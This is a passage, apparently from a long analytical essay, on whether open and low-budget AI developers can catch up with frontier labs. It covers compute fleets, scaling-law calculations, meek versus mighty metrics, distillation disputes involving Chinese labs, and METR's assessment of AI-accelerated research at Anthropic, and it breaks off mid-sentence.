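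The price of a leading machine helps explain why. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems built since 2019 and describes a shift from scientific tools to industrial machines. The largest in March 2025 had 200,000 chips and hardware worth $7 billion, and the cost of the top machines had been doubling every year. A rich state could afford one, but hardly any university could.

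### Training runs and experiments

The most obvious use of more chips is to train a bigger model, or to train one of the same size for longer. Epoch estimates that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once.

However, final training runs take up only a small part of a lab's research compute. At MiniMax the share was about 12%, excluding its video models, though Epoch AI gives a range of 6% to 24%. Epoch AI also found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. An idea that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, so labs have to test it at several sizes. A lab with a tenth of the chips must test fewer ideas or use smaller models, and it is more likely to discover a mistake in the middle of an expensive run.

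People who download a finished model get the results of all this for nothing. They don't get any chips to run it on.

### One hard task or many separate ones

An operator with spare chips can let the model think longer about one task or run more copies on different tasks. Longer thinking runs into diminishing returns fairly quickly.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

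1 − (1 − 0.2)^n

which comes to 67% for 5 attempts, 89% for 10 and 99% for 20. The second ten attempts cost as much as the first ten and add only ten percentage points. With twenty *different* problems of the same difficulty, twenty attempts solve four on average, and forty attempts on forty problems solve eight. The gain in the first case is really smaller than the formula suggests, since a model that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it every time, and somebody has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

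One long chain of reasoning cannot be spread over a million chips, because the model writes one token at a time. Each token also takes more computing resources as the text before it grows. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models Kimi K2.6 running on all of the world's newest Nvidia chips at the end of 2025. With 8,000 tokens of input per request, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second. With 16 times as much input (128,000 tokens), which is closer to what an agent deals with in a big software project, they could produce 500 million, or one-fortieth as many.

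The hacking results for GPT-5.3-Codex fit this pattern of diminishing returns, although they show that returns can stay high for a while. Five times as many tokens let the model handle tasks about 3.4 times as long, which is less than proportional but still well worth having for an operator who cares about one particular target.

### The same model on two fleets

If a research institute ran Kimi K2.6 on 1,000 H100-equivalents and OpenAI ran the same weights on its whole fleet, estimated at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, OpenAI would have about 1,740 times as much computing power for running the model.

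Epoch estimates that one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips produces about 400,000 output tokens per second with this model on short requests. A GB200 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so the rack counts as 182. The two fleets can then produce

institute: 1,000 ÷ 182 × 400,000 ≈ 2.2 million tokens per second

OpenAI: 1,740,000 ÷ 182 × 400,000 ≈ 3.8 billion tokens per second

Both figures are 40 times lower for agents with long inputs. If each agent writes 35 tokens per second, the lowest speed that Epoch thinks users will accept, the institute can run about 1,600 agents at once and OpenAI about 2.7 million. If a task takes a million output tokens and the model succeeds 30% of the time, the institute completes roughly 1,400 tasks a day and OpenAI 2.5 million.

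Different assumptions about speed or task length would change these numbers a lot, but not their ratio. Even with the same model weights, the amount of work done would differ by a factor of about 1,700. And the institute has far more resources than a hobbyist. Its 1,000 chips would cost over $17 million a year at $2 per chip-hour, which is close to what Epoch assumes Anthropic paid in 2024.

In practice, the ratio should be smaller, for several reasons. OpenAI used only about half of its compute in 2025 to run models for users and used the rest for research, which lowers the ratio from 1,740 to 870. Those users also decide what most of the running copies do, and a company serving a billion people can't move all its chips to a project of its own without abandoning its customers.

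The work also has to divide into independent pieces. Checking 100,000 programs for faults does, more or less. Designing one aeroplane doesn't, because some decisions have to wait for others. If a fraction s of a job must happen in sequence, then n copies can speed it up by at most

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

a rule that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. With 1,740 copies in place of one and just 1% of the job in sequence, the job goes about 95 times faster. With 10% in sequence it goes less than 10 times faster. The huge fleet is therefore much better at doing many things than at doing one thing quickly.

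H100-equivalents are also an imperfect unit here because they count calculations, while agents with long inputs depend heavily on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory. Over one recent year, capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times while raw compute grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A fleet of new chips therefore does more agent work than its H100-equivalent count suggests, and the companies that buy the most new chips benefit first.

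Any fleet of chips can run more agents if they use small, efficient open models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents that use efficient open models. The institute would gain from switching to such a model, but so would OpenAI, which can download it just as easily.

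### Does openness leave power where it was?

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* that talk of "open" AI distracts from how concentrated the industry is. In their view, people base their hopes for open AI on open-source software, but AI also requires compute, data and a way to reach users, and publishing a model's weights does not give others any of these. Their 2023 working paper, which Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, describes these resources as "pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies".

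The ownership figures since then support them. Open models stayed within months of the frontier throughout 2024 and 2025, but the five largest owners' share of compute still rose by eight percentage points. Large cloud companies also host open models for paying customers, so some of what people spend on open models goes to the same owners. And having a model's weights doesn't give anyone a billion users, or the data that a company can collect from serving them.

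Moonshot's shortage of chips after launching Kimi K3 also supports them. Forkast (2026) reported that the company had to stop selling new subscriptions within four days.

But a week after that, Moonshot published the weights, and anyone with a suitable server could run Kimi K3 or sell access to it. Customers of a closed developer have to buy from that developer unless it has licensed another host. Kimi K3 also cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Claude Fable 5. A developer can still charge more for a better model, but open models limit how much it can charge for abilities they already have.

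Widder, Whittaker and West are right about the power to act on a large scale and the power to build the next model, but less convincing on the power to exclude. Frontier abilities usually reach home computers within about a year, and after that no owner of data centres can stop people from using them in small amounts. That may be all the independence that matters to a doctor who wants one private assistant, but it isn't nearly enough for a government that wants a million agents at work or wants to be sure of a better model next year.

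## Can a fixed budget catch up with a growing one?

A fixed budget can catch up with a growing one on some measures while falling further behind every year on others, even when the same two models are compared. Suppose a university group spends the same small sum on training a model each year, while a large AI company keeps multiplying its budget. The group still makes progress because its money buys more over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But cheaper chips and better methods also help the company, which has a growing budget as well. Pilz and colleagues expected big spenders to keep their lead unless performance reached a ceiling.

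Two years later, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson of MIT argued in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that the lead would shrink anyway. They calculate that models with little money behind them, which they call "meek", end up almost as good as the best.

### A thousand dollars against a growing budget

The calculation measures performance by *prediction error*, which researchers call loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the error is the average of −ln(p) over a long text. An error of 2.55 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 8%, and an error of 1.7 means about 18%. Error falls as a power of compute:

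L(C) = A × C^(−α) + L₀

- L is the prediction error.
- C is *effective compute*, the number of calculations in training, scaled up to give credit for better algorithms.
- A = 1070 sets the scale.
- α = 0.155 sets how fast the error falls. Ten times the compute removes about 30% of the error above the floor.
- L₀ = 1.7 is the floor. No model can get below it, because human text is partly unpredictable.
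- C₀ = 10^20 calculations is the starting compute, or $1,000 at 10^17 calculations per dollar.
- t is the number of years since $1,000 was enough to train a leading model, which was around 2017.
- g_h = 1.4 is the yearly improvement in hardware per dollar.
- g_alg = 2.8 is the yearly improvement in algorithms.
- g_i = 3.57 is the yearly growth in the frontier developer's spending.

Everyone benefits from g_h and g_alg, but only the frontier developer has g_i. The fixed budget's effective compute therefore grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92-fold a year, and the frontier developer's grows 14-fold. The floor is the same for both and cancels out, which leaves

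gap(t) = A × (3.92^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−α)

At the start, each model's error above the floor is 1070 × (10^20)^(−0.155) = 0.85.

| Year | Frontier budget | Fixed budget: error above floor | Frontier: error above floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 |

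The gap opens because the frontier developer's money takes it down the curve faster. It closes because the curve flattens, so that the frontier developer pays more and more for less and less, while the fixed budget is still on the steeper part. Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the turning point:

t = ln[ln(g_h × g_alg × g_i) ÷ ln(g_h × g_alg)] ÷ (α × ln g_i) ≈ 3.3 years

At that moment the two models typically assign probabilities of 12% and 15% to the right token. By year 20, both probabilities are about 18%. The frontier developer would by then be spending roughly what the world economy produces in a year, so the last row is a calculation rather than a forecast.

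The date of the peak depends on the exponent. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) takes 0.155 from the 2022 "Chinchilla" study and reports 0.178 for Epoch AI's version of the same curve. An exponent of 0.178 would bring the peak forward to 2.9 years. An older study by Kaplan and colleagues found 0.057, which would put the peak at about nine years. However, Kaplan's team used small models and fitted a curve without a floor. Pearce and Song show that the Chinchilla formula produces a similarly low exponent when analysed the same way, so the higher figures are the better guide.

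The model's budgets don't match history very well. In the model, the frontier developer spends about $2 million in 2023, whereas GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. But putting $100 million into the formula only raises the 2023 gap from 0.17 to 0.20, because even fifty times more money makes little difference that far down the curve.

Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would have to see to tell which of two models predicts it better. An observer who accepts a 5% risk of being wrong needs about 2.65 ÷ gap tokens. That comes to 13 tokens at the peak, 30 at year 10 and 220 at year 20, when the gap is 0.012. Real readers would need far more, but 220 tokens is less than a page, so the models are not interchangeable even then.

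The lag in time keeps growing. In year t, the fixed budget reaches the effective compute that the frontier developer had in year 0.52t, so it is 4.8 years behind at year 10 and 9.6 years behind at year 20. The gap in error still shrinks, because a year of lag corresponds to a smaller difference in error over time.

### Running a model instead of training one

Most people with $1,000 would download a language model or pay for access to one rather than train their own, so Gundlach and colleagues also consider a user who can spend one cent per million tokens. They estimate from past price falls that the size of model this user can afford to run grows ninefold a year. Developers who use their compute efficiently enlarge the training data along with the model, so a model ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much compute to train. The user's effective compute therefore grows by 9² ×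 2.8, or about 227-fold a year, compared with 14-fold at the frontier. Before long the user can afford to run the best existing model, which closes the gap.

This version assumes that somebody lets the user run that model and that prices keep falling ninefold a year. The second assumption looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025, because chip rental prices rose in 2026.

The paper's evidence is thin but points the same way. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens quickly closed in on the best models at any price. For training budgets, the researchers lacked good data on compute, so they used parameter count instead. On that measure the gap looked constant or even growing, and they call the result inconclusive.

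### Meek and mighty measures

Prediction error has a floor, and the argument depends on it. In 2026 the three researchers and two colleagues asked what happens with other measures. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, write P(C) for the performance that a model reaches with effective compute C, and assume only that P is smooth and never falls as C rises. Let a be the yearly growth factor of the fixed budget's effective compute and b the frontier developer's, with b > a > 1. They call P a *meek* metric if, for all such a and b and every starting point C₀,

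P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

Any other P is a *mighty* metric, on which the frontier developer keeps some lead for good.

The paper's first theorem is that every metric with an upper limit is meek. The developer with a fixed budget and the frontier developer both keep improving, but neither can pass the limit, so their performances must approach the same highest value. For example, if the metric is a percentage score, the frontier developer cannot exceed 100% however much it spends.

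Metrics without a limit can go either way, and the boundary between them is the function log log C. Under a mild condition on the shape of the curve, an unbounded P is meek exactly when

P(C) ÷ log log C → 0 as C → ∞

For the fixed budget to catch up, P has to grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Taking the logarithm of each side's compute once gives t × log b + log C₀ for the frontier developer and t × log a + log C₀ for the fixed budget. As t grows, the ratio of the two settles at log b ÷ log a. A second logarithm turns that constant ratio into a constant difference. With yearly factors of 14 and 3.92, the difference approaches ln(1.93), or 0.66, and does not shrink to zero. If performance grows with log C instead, the frontier developer's lead increases by 1.27 every year.

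The function log log C grows very slowly. Squaring the compute C, say from 10^20 to 10^40 calculations, raises it by only 0.69. Hardly any unbounded measure that people care about grows more slowly, so the question is nearly always whether the measure has a ceiling.

Fogelson and colleagues also prove that a metric is meek when compute grows exponentially if and only if it is meek when compute grows as a power of time. A slowdown from exponential to power-law growth would delay convergence without changing which metrics converge.

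### The same models on two scales

Whether cheap machines have caught up at chess depends on the measure. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, and a supercomputer can do no better, so cheap machines have caught up in the share of games won against humans. But when two engines play each other, the stronger one still wins more often, and playing strength may keep rising with many more orders of magnitude of compute.

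Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be right. The other wants to hand over the longest possible job at a tolerable risk of failure. The difference between an expensive model and a cheap one will shrink for the first engineer and grow for the second.

They illustrate this with data from METR, a research group that measures the *time horizon* of AI agents. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. In their example the frontier's horizon doubles every seven months. A fixed-budget model starts level with GPT-4 in March 2023 and follows the same path at 55% of the speed. Their published formula gives these figures, with the frontier model first in each pair:

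| Measure | October 2026 | March 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 84% and 50% | almost 100% and 97% |
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 61% and 23% | almost 100% and 92% |
| Longest task at 50% success | 6.7 hours and 1 hour | 14,300 hours and 67 hours |

On one-hour tasks, the gap shrinks from 34 percentage points to under 3. But over the same years, the longest tasks the frontier model can handle go from about seven times as long as the fixed-budget model's to about 210 times as long. By the end, the frontier model can handle tasks that take seven years of full-time work, while the fixed-budget model can handle tasks that take less than two weeks.

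Long tasks stretch small differences because errors accumulate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task of n steps in which the model gets each step wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. To finish the whole task with probability q, it can attempt

n = ln(q) ÷ ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln(q) ÷ ε

steps. For a 50% chance of success, that means 69 steps if the model is right 99% of the time and 693 steps if it is right 99.9% of the time. Less than one percentage point of accuracy makes the feasible task ten times longer. Real models don't fit this neatly. In the same researchers' experiments, accuracy per step changed over a long task, and models sometimes corrected their own mistakes.

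The same reasoning applies to the $1,000 example. If errors per step are proportional to the prediction error above the floor, the frontier model can handle tasks 1.9 times as long at year 3.3, 7 times as long at year 10 and about 52 times as long at year 20. The gap in error falls from 0.20 to 0.01 over the same period.

The right scale depends on the use. A clinic that wants its letters typed without mistakes is like the first engineer, and so is anyone worried about a dangerous skill that matters once a model reaches a fixed level. A drug company that wants to hand over a two-year research project is like the second.

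### How much of the progress is shared?

The $1,000 calculation assumes that better algorithms give every developer the same 2.8-fold gain each year. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, checked this against 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how a model's MMLU-Pro score depended on its training compute, release period and developer. Reaching a late-2024 score in early 2023 would have taken 7.5 times as much compute, which implies roughly 3.5-fold progress a year, slightly faster than assumed. Oddly, all of the estimated gain came before July 2024, with no further gain in the last nine months.

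The results also fit the distinction between reaching a fixed target and keeping up with the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold. At the frontier, training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold and accounted for 80 to 90% of the best models' performance. The compute figures for large closed models are outside estimates, and the study excluded reasoning models, which use extra compute while answering.

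Some developers needed far less compute than others to reach the same score, so some know-how stays private. Fogelson and colleagues accept that this slows the catch-up, but point out that only a complete end to shared progress would stop it.

A developer with a small budget may also gain less from an algorithm that everyone knows. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without the main inventions of recent years. Most gave the same benefit at every size tested. The big exception was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending these trends, they estimate that progress from 2012 to 2023 made training about 3,360 times more efficient on a 2023 frontier budget, but only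 about 20 times on a very small one.

Their largest models had 29 million parameters, so the estimate for the frontier goes far beyond anything they measured. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises this "heroic" extrapolation across five orders of magnitude but still takes the basic finding seriously. Other data can't yet settle whether algorithms help more at larger scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) wanted to test this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, but had too few frontier models of different sizes.

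Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured progress on budgets of up to 10^19 calculations, a tenth of the starting compute in the $1,000 example. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a public training method and a public body of text they considered representative. They trained models with different pairings of the two and found a combined gain of only 1.57-fold a year. If the fixed budget improves at that rate while the frontier developer keeps improving 2.8-fold a year, the gap peaks at 0.36 after about four years. It is still 0.24 at year 10 and falls to 0.09 only around year 18. This calculation is rough because they measured scores on easy exam questions, not prediction error.

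Faster shared progress has the opposite effect. Epoch AI's best guess is that better algorithms and data together improve efficiency tenfold a year, with a range from 2 to 50. If everyone benefits equally, the gap at year 10 is 0.01 under the best guess and runs from 0.15 to 0.001 across the range. The long-run result holds in all these cases, but its timing depends heavily on the rate of efficiency improvement, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

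### A fixed body of text

Both models in the calculation learn to predict the same kind of human text, and they converge because they run out of things to learn from it. Frontier developers now also train models on text written by other models and by trial and error on tasks. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their argument holds under these methods, since a model can then learn skills it could not learn from any amount of human text. A model trained on a million programming tasks improves along a different curve, and its error on ordinary web text no longer measures how far ahead its developer is.

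Patel and Han found that better public data made training 12 times more efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. A small developer can use public data as well as anyone, but it can't use a collection of tasks that a rival has paid for and kept private.

Average error over all text can also hide large differences in skill. Very few tokens on the web are answers to arithmetic problems, so a model that has learned arithmetic has almost the same average error as one that hasn't, even though the difference matters a great deal to people who need those answers.

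### If frontier budgets stop growing

Spending cannot grow 3.57-fold a year for long. If the frontier budget stops growing after year 5, at $580,000, the gap in error at year 10 is 0.064 instead of 0.088. Gundlach and colleagues were surprised by how little such changes matter. The reason is again that the frontier developer was already on the flat part of the curve.

The change matters more when measured by task length. Both sides now improve at the same rate, so the frontier developer permanently keeps 580 times the compute. Under the simple model of steps, the tasks its models can do stay 2.7 times as long, whereas with continued growth they would be 7 times as long by year 10 and the gap would keep widening. Fogelson and colleagues therefore regard AI companies' revenue as one of the most important things to watch. If bigger models stop earning enough extra revenue to cover their cost,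 the difference in compute may begin to shrink.

### Contests in which only rank counts

Sometimes performance matters only in comparison with an opponent's. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. A model with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. The same thing happens in a lottery where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. The stronger player's chance of winning is then

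C₁ ÷ (C₁ + C₂)

where C₁ is its own compute and C₂ its opponent's. Apply this to the $1,000 example, in which hardware and algorithms help both sides equally and only the ratio of budgets matters. The frontier model wins 78% of games after one year and almost 99% after 3.3 years, when the gap in error is at its peak. After ten years it loses about one game in 336,000. So its dominance keeps growing throughout the years in which the gap in error shrinks.

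That holds only as long as there is something left to improve. On a 9-by-9 board, Jones could train a model to almost perfect play in about three hours on one consumer graphics card, and after that more compute is useless. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports a similar link between compute and playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago. No one knows whether the link carries over to a lawsuit or a cyberattack. Still, few real conflicts have a known perfect strategy, and an opponent can steer towards situations that the weaker side has never seen.

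In the extreme case, the best performer gets the whole reward. Fogelson and colleagues mention a government contract that goes to the model with the highest score. Even if two models both approach 100%, the better-funded one is always slightly ahead and wins the contract every time. The theorems on meek metrics don't cover such rewards, because the rewards depend on the performance of both models at once.

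A very small lead is worth this much only if the contest can detect it. Financial trading comes close to meeting this condition. Pilz and colleagues note that a marginal speed advantage can be enough to profit from tiny market inefficiencies. But if the officials awarding the contract test each model on a few dozen questions, luck will far outweigh a difference of a hundredth of a percentage point, and the choice will be nearly random.

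### The next few years

The theorems describe what happens in the limit and give no dates. On a meek metric, a gap that starts at zero has to widen before it can close, and it peaks later for harder tasks. In the example based on METR's data, the gap on one-hour tasks peaks in autumn 2026. On four-hour tasks it peaks at 47 percentage points around the start of 2028, and the same formula puts the peak for 40-hour tasks at about 66 points in 2030. On week-long projects, the frontier would therefore pull away for the rest of the decade, even though the gap eventually closes. Fogelson and colleagues call these figures stylised estimates and do not offer them as forecasts.

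The fixed budget also poorly describes the companies behind today's leading open models. Moonshot and Z.ai spend more each year, and their users get the resulting models without paying for the training. This is one reason measured lags are months long, while the $1,000 developer is almost five years behind by year 10.

Both papers compare one model with another. Fogelson and colleagues leave for later work the question of what an actor gains by using a growing supply of compute to do more tasks at once. A small operator with the same weights can still do far fewer tasks at once.

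## What else could widen or narrow the gap?

A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute can keep up if it gets more out of each chip. In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI examined three ways of doing so: inventing better methods than the richer lab, copying the richer lab's inventions, and training on the outputs of its models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer lab more than the richer one. For example, a new algorithm that halves the compute every lab needs does not reduce a tenfold compute advantage.

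Two other things could affect the gap as much. The strongest models now speed up research at the labs that own them, and every open model depends on a company or state deciding to give it away.

### Inventing and copying

A shortage of chips can encourage invention. A lab with small training runs loses less when an unusual idea fails, and DeepSeek in particular has found several ways to save compute. But testing ideas also takes compute, and the richer labs can pay researchers more. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for purchasing power, the difference is around twofold. Google and OpenAI also made most of the biggest advances, including reasoning models. Ho therefore expects the poorer labs to invent more slowly, if anything.

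There is better evidence that copying can narrow the gap. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of the release of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. The team knew only the outline of AlphaFold's design. Its program scored about 80 on a standard measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold's 90, and probably needed less compute. Several labs also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1.

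Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe a cycle in which a closed lab takes the lead with a breakthrough, then loses it as others work out what the lab did. In their tests, open models needed 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the agent era. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. Three eras are very few for a trend, though, and the latest catch-up took six months if GPT-5.2 marks the start of the agent era instead. The frontier also advances while open models catch up. Kimi K2.6, the model that passed Opus 4.5, came out in April 2026, the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

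Even a lab that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, and they could skip the experiments if copying gave them everything they needed. The richer labs can copy too, especially from developers that publish their weights and methods. But Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, sees one advantage for China in that its labs openly build on each other's published work, whereas much technical knowledge in Silicon Valley spreads through private conversations between friends.

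### How distillation works

Distillation goes further than copying a method, because the poorer lab makes direct use of what the richer lab's compute has produced. In its usual form it has four steps:

1. The developer collects prompts, such as programming tasks or science questions.
2. A stronger "teacher" model answers them, ideally with its reasoning written out.
3. The developer discards wrong or badly written answers.
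4. The "student" model trains on the rest, learning to predict each answer token by token.

In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, quotes a former Alibaba engineer, according to whom the attraction is that one expensive query can be used again and again.

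In the original, stricter form of distillation, the student model is trained to match the probabilities that the teacher model gave to every possible next token, not just the token it produced. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model because its developer doesn't reveal those probabilities. Many developers also hide the model's reasoning, partly to make distillation harder.

DeepSeek's own experiments give an idea of how much ability transfers from one model to another. The company trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples (roughly 4 billion tokens) from its reasoning model R1. The scores below are percentages.

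| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

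The 7-billion-parameter student keeps 95% of its teacher's score on MATH but only 69% on GPQA. The smallest student still solves most of the MATH problems, but it does little better than guessing on GPQA, where each question has four possible answers. So a demonstration based on one easy test can make distillation look far more powerful than it is.

### Why it saves several-fold compute but probably not tenfold

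Ho finds that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score by a factor of a hundred or more on the MATH benchmark, but only several-fold on GPQA. The evidence on broader ability is patchy, but it also suggests a several-fold saving. Olmo 3, an open model from the American research institute Ai2, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models are distilled from larger ones and probably have several times fewer parameters, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

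The saving may not reach tenfold. Small student models lose ability, as DeepSeek's results show, and distilled models often do worse on tasks that their developers did not train them for. The mini models, for example, are weak at recalling facts.

The student also needs *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training makes successful behaviour more likely. Most of the compute goes on producing the attempts, and the student has to produce its own, although a teacher's answers can give it a better start.

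If distillation lets a lab use a quarter of the compute it would otherwise need, a tenfold compute disadvantage shrinks to 2.5-fold. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that effective compute at the frontier grows 14-fold a year. At that rate, a fourfold saving equals about six months of progress. This conversion is rough, but it suggests that without distillation, open models could be several months further behind and still compete.

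### The dispute over China's progress

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. In the Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of example answers in the corresponding stage of its training. Lambert thinks this much data could have meaningfully improved the two companies' models, but that DeepSeek's share was too small to matter.

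American officials went much further. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) called distillation the "critical core" of model development at six Chinese companies. In November, Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

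The three agencies allege that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026), Lambert argues that Fable 5 probably had no effect on the model because the timing was too tight. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only about five weeks after Fable 5 went on general sale, which left time for some late fine-tuning but not much more. The agencies' advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025", although neither was publicly available until later in 2025. The agencies may have good evidence that the companies collected data on a large scale, but their account of which data went into which model warrants more caution.

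Lambert, who has built open models at Ai2, expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training. He thinks it is most useful when a lab enters a field where it has little experience, such as research-level physics. Developers of open models have sometimes had better results distilling from a smaller model than from the strongest one. DeepSeek showed early on that it could train a reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, without starting from example answers, although the result was less polished.

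This makes it unlikely that progress in China would stop if its labs lost access to answers from American models. The blog Interconnected predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs most, because companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data. No one has measured the effect, since no long interruption has happened.

China's commerce ministry calls distillation a neutral technique that developers around the world use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state newspaper *Global Times*. The ministry had said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models, CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports. At least one American company, Thinking Machines Lab, did so openly. It trained its Inkling model from scratch but began fine-tuning it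 on answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, so a small American lab may find it legally easier to distill a Chinese model than an American one.

### When models speed up research on models

A lab can use its best model to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. If that makes its researchers more productive, they find better training methods sooner, and the next model helps them even more. The richest labs benefit first, because they have the strongest models and the most chips to run them on. In April, Ho thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. He warned that it could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

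Seven months later, METR published the most detailed outside study of the effect so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

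The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, or its earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress.

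METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't check this figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If it is right, its secret know-how is part of its lead. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

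### How much faster do the researchers have to be?

If overall progress doubles, researchers must have become much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training compute. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, so methods have to account for the whole increase. Let s be the yearly progress from better methods and c the yearly progress from more training compute, both measured on a logarithmic scale. Doubling the total requires a new rate s′ such that

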